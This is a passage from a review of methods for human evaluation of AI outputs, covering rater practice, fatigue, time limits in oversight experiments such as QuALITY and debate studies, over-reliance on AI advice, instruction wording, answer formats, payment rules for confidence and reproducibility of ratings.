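The benefit of practice may depend on the same clues recurring. Milička and colleagues generated all the AI texts with one model and one standard instruction, so participants could learn the patterns in that model's writing. But participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment barely improved, even though they saw the correct answer after every question. Their questions covered subjects as different as chemistry and law, so the answer to one rarely helped with the next.

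Feedback also requires a reference answer, so raters can train only on questions with known answers. That training helps only if the AI makes similar mistakes on the questions they later judge.

Clark and colleagues briefly trained people before asking them to identify machine-written texts. Some received a list of useful and misleading clues, some saw labelled examples with explanations, and others compared a labelled human text with a machine-written one. According to a summary by Milička and colleagues, all three methods raised accuracy, but only the improvement from examples was statistically significant. This favours examples but doesn't show that they were better than the other methods, because the differences between methods may be due to chance.

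### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters judge the same outputs, discuss their disagreements, and agree on how to apply the definitions. Researchers often run one before collecting their main data, but they rarely compare raters who had a session with raters who didn't, so it is hard to separate the session's effect from the effect of seeing the task again.

*How2Everything* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.273 when raters first looked for critical failures in AI-written instructions for everyday procedures. The researchers revised the training materials several times and added examples of the boundary between a harmless variation and a critical failure. In the final data, alpha was 0.307 when raters had to agree on where the first failure occurred, and higher when they only had to agree on whether there was one. The examples probably helped, but they may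 also have changed what the raters counted as a failure. If so, agreement rose partly because the question became easier.

Comparing raters with experts before and after a session is more informative than measuring only how much the raters agree with each other. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven trained annotators coded AI replies on 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded the replies again. The researchers scored both rounds against labels from three experts. But the annotators judged the same replies twice, so they may have remembered the workshop's conclusions without being able to apply them to new cases. The study also had no group that coded twice without attending the workshop.

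Even long training may not produce reliable labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes linguists in training who spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement remained too low for the researchers to consider the labels reliable. The researchers also struggled to assess the labels because they did not know which part of a text each annotator had focused on. Asking annotators to mark the relevant words would have helped show whether they disagreed about the definition or were looking at different parts of the text.

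### Fatigue and drift

Long projects also give raters time to get worse. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked through seven batches between March and May. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. (The researchers used a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance.)

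Fatigue is an obvious explanation. The students also began to give longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But careful labelling of tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6, given the mix of labels in the final dataset, so the later runs were only slightly longer than expected.

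Working speed doesn't explain the decline. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their pace had levelled off.

The clearest pattern was that the students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams led the students to spread later batches over more days. But it is surprising that three people working independently would label 901 tweets almost simultaneously. The software hid their labels from one another, but they may have sat together and talked. If so, conferring explains part of their early agreement, and some of the apparent decline came from starting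 to work alone. The study had no reference answers, so it can't show whether the labels became less accurate.

These results also cast doubt on a common check for inattention, which is whether a rater's pace stays steady. The Setswana students' agreement fell after their pace had levelled off, so a steady pace is weak evidence of steady attention. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports how long each annotator spent on 60 pairs of stories, in the order they read them. The researchers kept the ratings of one very fast annotator, partly because the pace stayed steady and the person was a professional reader. They also found that removing this annotator changed the overall results by at most 1.9 percentage points. The conclusions therefore did not depend on that person, but removing a single careless rater from a group of several might have just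 as little effect.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) found no fatigue within a session. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges chose which of two opinion pieces they thought a person had written. Tabach had warned one writer in each pair that AI-detection software would scan the text. The judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their comparisons, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

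This is a weak test of fatigue. Judges averaged only eight comparisons each, usually from 150-word previews, and could leave when they got bored. Only 76 of the 315 sessions reached the end. There was also no correct answer, because both writers had access to an AI chatbot, so the figures measure preferences, which might stay the same even if judges became careless. And a decline like the one among the Setswana students, which took about two months, would not appear in a single session. Researchers running a long project could detect such a decline by mixing in outputs with known answers throughout and giving each rater the outputs in a different random order, so that harder material doesn't consistently come last.

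## What a time limit changes

Google DeepMind's fact-checkers slowed down from one round to the next, which made the effect of practice hard to isolate. Many oversight experiments control time with a limit. Wen and colleagues, for example, allowed three minutes for a question about a text and ten for a program.

### Time allowed, time used and evidence within reach

A limit sets only the longest time a rater can take. Many raters finish early because they have found the answer or given up looking. If nearly everyone finishes early, a longer limit will make little difference.

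It also matters whether the rater could find the evidence in the time available. In one minute, a rater with a search function can check that a quotation appears in a story, but can't work out a character's motives from scattered scenes. If the evidence is a proof step the rater can't follow, even an hour may not be enough.

Researchers set time limits partly to save money, because they pay for raters' time. In sandwiching experiments, they also use limits to deliberately make raters weaker than the model. This handicap is convenient because researchers can easily remove it by giving the same kind of person enough time to supply the reference answer.

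### Building QuALITY

Bowman and colleagues took their stories from QuALITY, a dataset for which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a time limit to find hard questions. Pang's team collected articles averaging about 5,000 tokens, most of them science fiction stories, and paid 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write questions with four possible answers.

To set the reference answers, three to five people read each article in full and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Pang and colleagues used the majority answer and dropped questions that had no majority or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions.

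Every question also went through a speed test. Five people read the question and the options at their own pace, then had 40 seconds to skim the article or search it for keywords. After the article disappeared, they had another five seconds to answer. If most of the five failed, the question went into a "hard" subset, which makes up half of the dataset, and its writer could earn a bonus.

People in the speed test answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. When three new people read the whole article, their majority vote matched the reference answer on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions. The gap between 48.2% and 93.5% slightly overstates the effect of time, because it compares individuals with a majority vote. Individual full readers matched the reference answer 91.2% of the time, although their own votes had helped to set it. Even so, the time limit must have lowered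 a typical reader's accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

The time limit hurt accuracy less as people gained practice. Accuracy in the speed test rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the question writers were getting feedback and bonuses to make their questions harder. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't find the answer, the share of answers they found rose from about 19% to 45%. Pang and colleagues think the people taking the test developed better ways to search.

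A longer time limit doesn't necessarily make raters more accurate. The four people in Bowman and colleagues' main results had five minutes per question and scored 48.6%, almost the same as people given 45 seconds in a speed test. Including an exceptionally fast reader, whom Bowman and colleagues left out, would raise the five-minute average only to about 57%. The people in the speed test had passed a demanding reading test, had far more practice and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Researchers therefore need to measure how well their raters do alone rather than infer it from the time limit.

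For most questions, hurried readers seem to struggle mainly to find the right paragraphs. Even on the hard questions, people who read the whole article said only 26.1% of the time that answering required a third of it or more. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses some of the stories, also reports that extracted paragraphs are enough for most questions. Pang and colleagues disagree, because their best model scored only 78.3% when given the sentences most similar to the correct answer. But that 2021 model may have failed to understand sentences that a person would have understood.

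Including bonuses, a speed-test answer cost about 33 cents and a full reader's answer about 73 cents. The time limit saved only 40 cents per answer because full readers answered 20 questions about each document they read. It would save much more if raters judged only one AI answer about each document.

### Arguments for readers with little time

Two experiments used QuALITY questions to test whether arguments for both sides help a reader who can't finish the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 writers read each story and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. They saw the story alone, with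 the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the existing arguments, because each side in a real debate can respond to the other. They tested 32 judges with no time limit for reading the arguments, kept the most accurate 16, and used those judges' reading times to choose a limit of five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain.

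| What judges saw with the story | 90-second study: correct | Five-minute study: correct | Five-minute study: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | 63–70% | | |
| Quotations | 72–74% | 74.8% | 17.1% |
| Quotations and arguments | 68–72% | 72.8% | 20.4% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | | 72.2% | 20.7% |

The ranges cover groups of questions that differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. The five-minute figures come from rounds in which judges had only a weak incentive to abstain. A stronger incentive made them abstain more, but arguments still made no significant difference.

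Quotations helped in the 90-second study, which makes sense if the main difficulty is finding the right passage. Arguments added no measurable benefit in either study. Judges may not have had time to read them, and some workers in an early pilot with a 60-second limit complained of this.

Most workers in Parrish and colleagues' 90-second study didn't use all their time. The median time was 57 seconds when workers saw arguments and 54 seconds when they saw only quotations. In the pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds produced almost the same accuracy. The study also found no correlation between a worker's average time and accuracy, but this is weaker evidence, because slow workers may be poorer readers who would do even worse if they hurried.

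The pay may explain why people stopped early. Workers earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. Someone who is right 65% of the time earns $16.40 an hour at 90 seconds per question and $24.60 at 60 seconds. Even if the extra 30 seconds raised their accuracy to 75%, they would earn only $18 an hour, so a longer limit does little for them.

The time limit is therefore probably not the main reason the arguments didn't help. Some arguments were also deliberately misleading, and about a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments. Neither study tested a time limit long enough for judges to read the whole story carefully, but judges with that much time would hardly need the arguments.

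### What happens when time runs out

Researchers also have to decide what to do with unfinished answers, and their choice can change the results.

| Study | Limit | Treatment of an unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | Counts as wrong |
| Parrish and colleagues, 90-second study | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | Counts as wrong |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | Current choice counts |
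| Worledge and colleagues | 10 minutes per case | Counts as "satisfied" |

Counting blank answers as wrong lowers accuracy. On questions with two options, a guess would be right half the time, so if 10% of answers are blank, accuracy is 5 percentage points lower than if those raters had guessed.

Counting unfinished items as "satisfied" biases errors toward missing unmet requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Before it does so in a debt case, staff should check that the creditor has met the legal requirements, such as suing in time. They spend about four minutes per case.

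The researchers built an AI assistant that gives a verdict on each requirement and cites the relevant part of the case file. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly decided who would work with the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and judged seven requirements in each. After ten minutes, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Under this rule, a student who doesn't reach a defect automatically misses it, but can't wrongly reject a sound requirement that they don't reach. Suppose students fail to reach a share *t* of the requirements and accept a share *f* of the defective ones they do reach. If defective and sound requirements are equally likely to go unfinished, then

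measured false positive rate = (1 − t)f + t

With 10% unfinished and *f* at 20%, the measured rate is 28%. If students wrongly reject 10% of the sound requirements they reach, the measured rate of that error falls to 9%.

Accuracy can hide missed defects because defects are rare. The published analysis covers 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without, and each set contains 1,428 requirements, of which 89 were defective. A student who did nothing until time ran out on every case would have been right on 93.8% of the requirements. Students were right on about 88.4% without the assistant and about 93.7% with it. More timeouts could therefore have raised the unassisted students' accuracy while reducing the number of defects they caught.

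Most of the gain in accuracy with the assistant came from fewer wrong rejections of sound requirements. The published rates imply that students wrongly rejected about 144 sound requirements without the assistant and 76 with it, and that they caught about 67 of the 89 defects without it and 75 with it.

Worledge and colleagues don't report how many answers the website filled in. The share was probably small, since students without the assistant averaged about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes per case. But students with the assistant averaged about 37 seconds, so those without it probably ran out of time more often. If so, the rule for filling in answers exaggerated how much the assistant helped students catch defects and understated how much it helped them avoid wrong rejections.

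A time limit can also hide differences in speed. Worledge and colleagues point out that if both groups had used the full ten minutes on every case, the assistant would have appeared to save no time.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recording unfinished answers separately. They can then calculate the results twice, once as if raters had accepted every unfinished item and once as if they had rejected every one. If the conclusion is the same both times, the timeouts don't matter much.

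### Experiments that vary time pressure

Time pressure can also change how much people rely on an AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. To create pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but people could still answer.

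In an experiment with 159 people, a countdown appeared in every other five-minute block. People who had no AI took 41 seconds per puzzle with the countdown and 63 seconds without it, with about the same accuracy. Those who always saw the AI's recommendation before answering gave the same inferior or wrong answer as the AI 56% of the time with the countdown and 51% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The comparison was also flawed because people who had experienced the countdown kept working quickly after it disappeared.

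Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which each of 316 people either always had the countdown or never had it. This time, the countdown significantly increased over-reliance on recommendations that people saw before answering (p = 0.008). The measure includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI, but those mistakes can't easily explain the increase, because the countdown hardly changed the accuracy of people working alone in the first experiment.

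Experts seem to respond to time pressure in a similar way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view, and each time they had a time limit on half of the images. A common measure of an adviser's influence is

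weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The AI's influence was greater under the time limit. Experts were no more likely to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI under the limit, but when they did, their errors were larger than without it. Overall, the AI still improved their estimates.

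Other experiments have found the opposite effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to change their first decision and accept the AI's advice. The difference may depend on when people see the recommendation, since copying it can save time if they haven't answered yet, but ignoring it can save time if they have. If so, a short limit will increase over-reliance in protocols that show the recommendation first and reduce it in those that ask for an answer first.

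People don't necessarily check an AI more carefully when they take longer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake spent longer on their decisions but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often.

### Is a hurried judge like an outclassed one?

It is debatable how much researchers can learn from hurried judges about judges who couldn't check a more capable AI even with plenty of time.

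Experts who are short of time and non-experts both have to rely on indirect evidence, and time may be the real constraint in some future oversight. If an AI writes more code in a day than a team can read in a month, even expert programmers will have to judge most of it in a hurry.

The main objection is that more time helps people who are rushed but may not help those who lack knowledge. Readers of QuALITY did far better when they had time to read the whole article, whereas having half an hour per question helped the skilled non-experts in GPQA very little. A rushed reader can also understand the right evidence once somebody points to it, but a reader without the necessary knowledge often can't.

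A protocol that works by directing people to the right evidence could therefore help judges who are short of time but fail with judges who lack expertise. The reverse is also possible, since a long, careful explanation might help a layperson with time to read it but be useless to someone with 90 seconds. So the two experiments on arguments are weak evidence about debate on technical questions, where Parrish and colleagues say debate might still help.

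In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the AI assistant raised accuracy by 28 percentage points on the timed QuALITY questions and by 18 points on the untimed MMLU exam questions. This fits the idea that an AI assistant helps more when people are rushed, but the two tests also differed in their questions, their participants and the model's own accuracy.

A better experiment would vary time and expertise together. Researchers could recruit physicists and chemists and give everyone questions from both fields, so that each person is a specialist on half the questions and an outsider on the rest. For each question, they would randomly assign a short or long time limit and either AI help or none. They could adjust the short limit until, without AI help, hurried specialists did about as well as outsiders with plenty of time. The results might look like these invented ones.

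| | Alone | With AI help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialists, 2 minutes | 50% | 75% |
| Specialists, 30 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| Outsiders, 2 minutes | 35% | 45% |
| Outsiders, 30 minutes | 50% | 55% |

Here, hurried specialists and unhurried outsiders are equally accurate alone, but the help adds 25 points for the specialists and only 5 for the outsiders. An experiment that used only hurried specialists would greatly overestimate how much the method helps outsiders. Hurried specialists would be a reasonable substitute for outsiders if both groups gained about the same amount from the help and accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often.

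None of the studies discussed here varied both expertise and the time limit, though researchers in medicine or aviation may have done so. In the closest one, a pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues varied the time limit and found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. But all 28 participants were trained in pathology, and the researchers analysed experience and time pressure separately, so the results don't show whether a time limit affects people with less knowledge differently.

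## What instructions, answer formats and pay change

Two raters with the same knowledge, practice and time can reach different verdicts if researchers give them differently worded questions, different answer options or different pay terms. Unlike expertise, these parts of a protocol are easy to change, and published studies often don't report them.

### The rater's own view or a written rule

To find out whether a chatbot's joke is offensive, a researcher can ask raters whether it offends them, or give them a written policy and ask whether the joke breaks it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive.

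Descriptive ratings show how many people object to the joke and which groups object most. A company that wants a model to follow its policy needs prescriptive ratings, which show whether the joke breaks that policy. Neither kind can replace the other, because a joke that breaks no rule may still offend most people.

Surveying opinion is expensive because it takes many raters from the right population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected the views of 641 people, but on only 15 texts. Having raters apply a rule takes fewer people, but somebody has to write the rule and decide whose view it expresses. Disagreement is then easier to act on, because either someone has misapplied the rule or it doesn't cover the case, and the researcher can fix both. When raters give their own views, the researcher can't easily tell a difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

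Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question and instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

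The figures imply that the rarer label made up roughly a fifth of the total in every group, so the prevalence problem doesn't explain the difference. The impersonal wording had little effect without the guidelines. People who received only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts, so they had probably fallen back on their own opinions.

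The guidelines made people more consistent, but a badly chosen definition of hate speech could have produced just as high a kappa.

Questions about correctness also require this choice, because raters can disagree about what "correct" means. If an AI reaches the right conclusion but supports it with one false statement, some raters will accept the answer and others will reject it, and both can defend their verdict. Researchers who want to measure accuracy should say in the instructions whether such an answer counts as correct, because the reference answer already depends on one rule or the other. They should leave the question open if they want to know what ordinary users find convincing.

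Even when raters are given detailed guidelines, researchers usually record only the verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that this leaves no record of which guideline the rater applied to each item. If raters also noted the guideline, a researcher could see whether two raters who disagreed had read the same guideline differently or had applied different ones.

### A vague word and a narrow set of examples

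Written definitions help only if raters can tell when a case meets them. The two readers in Mao's astronomy study agreed on fewer than half the items. They had to mark a research question as "answered" if later papers substantially answered it, and "partially addressed" if they made important progress but left the core question unresolved. The codebook didn't specify how much evidence was enough. Suppose a question asks whether a planet's atmosphere contains unusually little water, and a later paper finds a normal amount but with a wide margin of error. A trusting reader could mark the question "answered" and a sceptical one "partially addressed".

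Mao thinks this accounts for part of the disagreement. He was the non-expert reader, and he marked far more questions as answered, and far fewer as ignored, than the professional team did. The difference in expertise may also have contributed. He proposes using fewer labels, replacing the vague terms with conditions a reader can check, and measuring agreement between people before using the labels to score anyone. A checkable condition might be whether a later paper reports a new measurement of the quantity in the question.

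The names of the labels may also affect ratings. When Mao replaced them with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word, an AI judge's new verdicts matched its old ones with a kappa of 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when he reran the judge with the same instructions. People may be less sensitive to label names, but this result is a reason to publish the exact labels.

Examples can make a definition clearer, but they can also narrow what people think of. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowd workers had written after reading instructions with examples. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 73% of those examples and about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name, in forms such as "What is the name", as did about 59% of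 the workers' questions.

To check whether those are simply the natural questions to ask, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the examples.

| Task and most common pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| How long events last ("how long") | 68% | 38% |
| Whom or what a text refers to ("What is the name") | 32% | 8% |

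The experiment is small, but both differences are large and in the same direction. "How long" is evidently a natural way to ask about duration, since it was common even without examples, but the examples made it much more common.

These people were writing questions, not judging answers, so the result applies to raters only by analogy. If every bad answer in a rater's instructions contains an invented citation, the rater may check citations carefully and overlook arithmetic mistakes. Examples are still worth including, because labelled ones helped Clark and colleagues' participants recognise machine-written text. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random sample of examples from a varied and growing pool. The examples would still influence people, but different people would miss different errors, so a majority vote could correct some of them.

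### Scores, comparisons, error marks and rubrics

Researchers also decide what form the answer takes. Most rating studies use one of four formats, or a combination.

| Format | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single score or verdict | Whether an output meets a fixed standard | Small differences, and the reason for the score |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two outputs is better, even by a little | Whether both are bad |
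| Error marking | Where the faults are and how serious they are | Faults with no clear location, such as a missing warning |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) | Which stated requirements an output meets | Faults that nobody put on the list |

Single scores also depend on how strict the rater is. If a generous rater gives one system's answer 4 out of 5 and a strict rater gives an equally good answer from another system 3, the first system wrongly appears better. A side-by-side choice avoids this because the same person judges both answers.

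An overall score can leave out important information about errors. In the English-to-Russian translation study by Popov and colleagues, professionals marked between five and six errors per translation on average, yet the overall scores calculated from such marks averaged 9.3 out of 10. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether a translation had some awkward phrases or a wrong name.

The study's assessors judged the same translations in pairs, side by side, and one at a time, reporting on each translation separately in both layouts. They found 39.3% of the reference errors side by side and 31.8% one at a time. When they marked an error as serious, it matched a serious error in the reference 63.2% of the time side by side and 57.1% one at a time. They also worked slightly faster side by side. Popov and colleagues estimate that 10,000 translations would take 1,625 hours in that layout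 and 1,717 hours one at a time.

A second translation probably helps because it shows the rater where to look. If one version has "next week" and the other has "tomorrow", at least one is likely to be wrong, and the rater can check the source. The researchers chose passages where the translations differed, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary material. It should disappear where both versions contain the same mistake, which is a concern in oversight if both outputs come from the same model.

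Seeing the translations side by side did less to help assessors choose the better one. They identified it only 3 percentage points more often, a difference of about nine out of 300 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

Annotators at the translation competitions that supplied the material had already marked the same translations using a simpler procedure, in which they highlighted errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. They found only 12.3% of the reference errors, but 61.9% of their marks matched the reference, a higher share than for the professionals. They seem to have marked only the clearest errors. In the 2025 competition, annotators spent about 68 seconds on each English-to-Russian translation, while Popov and colleagues' assessors took a median of five minutes. The people, the time and the instructions all differed, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the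 format alone.

Comparisons don't always improve ratings, and Subasic and colleagues dropped them after pilot studies. A finer scale gives more information only if raters can tell its levels apart. Participants in the pilots found a five-point scale for similarity of style confusing, so the researchers reduced it to three points.

Rubrics divide a broad judgement into parts. Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI attach a rating scale to each criterion and have experts write down their reasons. Two experts who applied the finished rubric for political neutrality to test material reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. That is respectable agreement for such a contested subject, but no comparison group judged the same replies without the rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubric contributed.

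Some researchers only ask people whether they approve of a score that an AI has already given. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people read an AI judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria and marked each one "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They approved 97.5%, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the judge was reliable. The evidence is weaker than that, because a person who would have given 6 out of 10 might also find 5 or 7 reasonable. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in altered scores. If people approved those nearly as often, the 97.5% approval rate would be little evidence that the judge was reliable.

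### Paying for confidence

A payment rule can also change what raters report. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters said whether a program was correct and how confident they were.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the rater's own opinion, that their verdict is right. The expected payments are

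100% confidence: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p

75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Claiming certainty has a higher expected payment than claiming 75% whenever 1 + 8*p* is greater than 2 + 2*p*, or *p* is above 1/6. With only two possible verdicts, a rater can always choose one they consider at least 50% likely, so claiming certainty always maximises their expected pay. Even a rater who tosses a coin can expect $5 for claiming certainty, compared with $2 for admitting that they are unsure.

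Statisticians call a payment rule proper if people maximise their expected pay by reporting what they really believe. Wen and colleagues say their rule is not proper, because they wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. Discouraging 50% made sense because their analysis counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a rater who had no idea whether a faulty program was correct would have received credit for catching the fault.

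The payment rule distorts the verdicts less than the confidence levels. At any stated confidence above 50%, raters can expect to earn more by choosing the verdict they think is more likely. The confidence levels are harder to interpret, because a rater who chose 100% may have been certain or may have worked out that it paid best on average. Some raters chose 75%, so not everyone was maximising expected pay.

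A quadratic rule would reward honest confidence. Let *r* be the stated probability that the verdict is right, and keep the same highest and lowest payments:

pay if right = 9 − 8(1 − r)²

pay if wrong = 9 − 8r²

The expected payment is then

9 − 8p(1 − p) − 8(r − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the rater reports, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*. Overstating or understating their confidence therefore lowers their expected pay. The next table compares the two rules when raters can choose only from the three levels.

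| Real belief in the verdict | Wen and colleagues' rule: 100% / 75% / unsure | Quadratic rule: 100% / 75% / unsure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | **$5.00** / $3.00 / $2.00 | $5.00 / $6.50 / **$7.00** |
| 75% | **$7.00** / $3.50 / $2.00 | $7.00 / **$7.50** / $7.00 |
| 90% | **$8.20** / $3.80 / $2.00 | **$8.20** / $8.10 / $7.00 |

Bold marks the best choice. Under the quadratic rule, it is always the level closest to the rater's real belief.

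But the quadratic rule pays $7 to someone who admits to knowing nothing, which leaves little reason to work harder. Suppose a rater could raise their confidence from 50% to 80% by testing the program. This would add $2.40 to their expected pay under Wen and colleagues' rule, but only 72 cents under the quadratic rule with any value of *r* allowed. Smaller payments don't solve the problem. If "unsure" paid $2 and a confident mistake $1, as in the actual study, a quadratic rule could pay only $2.33 for a confident correct verdict.

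The best payment rule depends on what the researcher needs. If only the verdict matters, a large bonus for being right makes sense. In their reading task, Wen and colleagues paid for the verdict alone, whatever confidence raters stated, so raters had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to think carefully about it.

### Hidden sources, order and what raters know about the model

Raters who know which system produced an output may judge the system's reputation instead of the output. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, so they didn't tell raters which version produced each output. They also made sure nobody saw the same question twice, because a rater who had worked out the answer from one version's output would have found it easier to judge the other's.

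Hiding who wrote a reply may not be enough if the reply's position gives it away. Subasic and colleagues didn't reveal who had written each reply, but the human writer's reply was always Option A and the other candidate was Option B. One annotator could rate up to 2,000 replies, which is enough to notice that Option A was usually good. Some annotators may have started to treat Option A as a model answer and judge Option B by how closely it resembled Option A instead of by whether it made sense.

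The position of an answer can also bias raters' choices. If two systems are equally good but raters choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time, a system that always appears on the left will seem to win 55 to 45. Randomising the sides removes this advantage on average and lets the researcher measure the preference for the left. Popov and colleagues found that reversing the order made no significant difference, but they tested only AI evaluators, so human raters might still have such a preference.

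Raters' beliefs about the model's accuracy also affect their ratings, even if they reason perfectly. Suppose a rater notices a flaw that is three times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the flaw lowers the odds that the answer is correct from 9:1 to 3:1, so the rater should still accept it. If the model is right only half the time, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and the rater should reject it.

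If the instructions don't say how accurate the AI is, raters have to guess, perhaps based on the last chatbot they used. Researchers who give an accuracy figure should give the one for the outputs in the study. If the study includes more wrong answers than the model usually produces, raters who are told only its usual accuracy will accept too many of them. Even a correct figure can change raters' verdicts, as may have happened when Recchia and colleagues told clinicians how rarely the AI matched the answer key.

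### Repeating published evaluations

If so many details affect ratings, a second team may get different results from what looks like the same study. Researchers in natural language processing have tried to find out how often this happens, but many attempts failed before anyone had rated anything. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Belz and colleagues, who concluded that unresponsive authors and flaws in the original experiments made it impossible to assess whether earlier human evaluations were reproducible, and called the situation a crisis.

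The ReproHum project organises repeats of human evaluations. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated part of a 2020 study in which people ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict, one written by a person and two by models. They collected new rankings for 40 claims, based on how well each explanation covered the important points. The new results differed slightly from the originals but supported the same main conclusions. Loakman and Lin had instructions from both the original researchers and the project's organisers, which many teams wouldn't have.

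Another ReproHum team, in *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), repeated an evaluation of software that detects missing or added content in translations. The original covered English-to-German and English-to-Chinese, but the team could find suitable annotators only for German, so even an evaluation with a complete protocol can be hard to repeat if it needs raters with uncommon skills.

Ratings can be very stable when researchers average over many people. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that when 30 new participants rated 30 of the study's items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. With another 30 participants and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. Individuals may have agreed much less, because the averages of two groups of 30 will correlate at about 0.97 even if any two people's ratings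 correlate at only 0.5. Researchers who use three raters per item can't expect the same stability. A small change of wording is also a much milder test than a new answer format.

Whether a repeat study succeeds also depends on what it is supposed to reproduce. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. Suppose 60% of raters preferred system A in the original study and 54% do in the repeat. The value has changed, but the finding that most raters prefer A still holds, and the conclusion that A's method is better may hold too. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that, in a joint project to repeat software experiments, most teams gave a yes-or-no answer on whether they had reproduced the results, but differed in how similar the results had to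 be.

The successful repeats are too few to give a general success rate. The studies they repeated are also probably better than average, since a team can only repeat a well-documented study.

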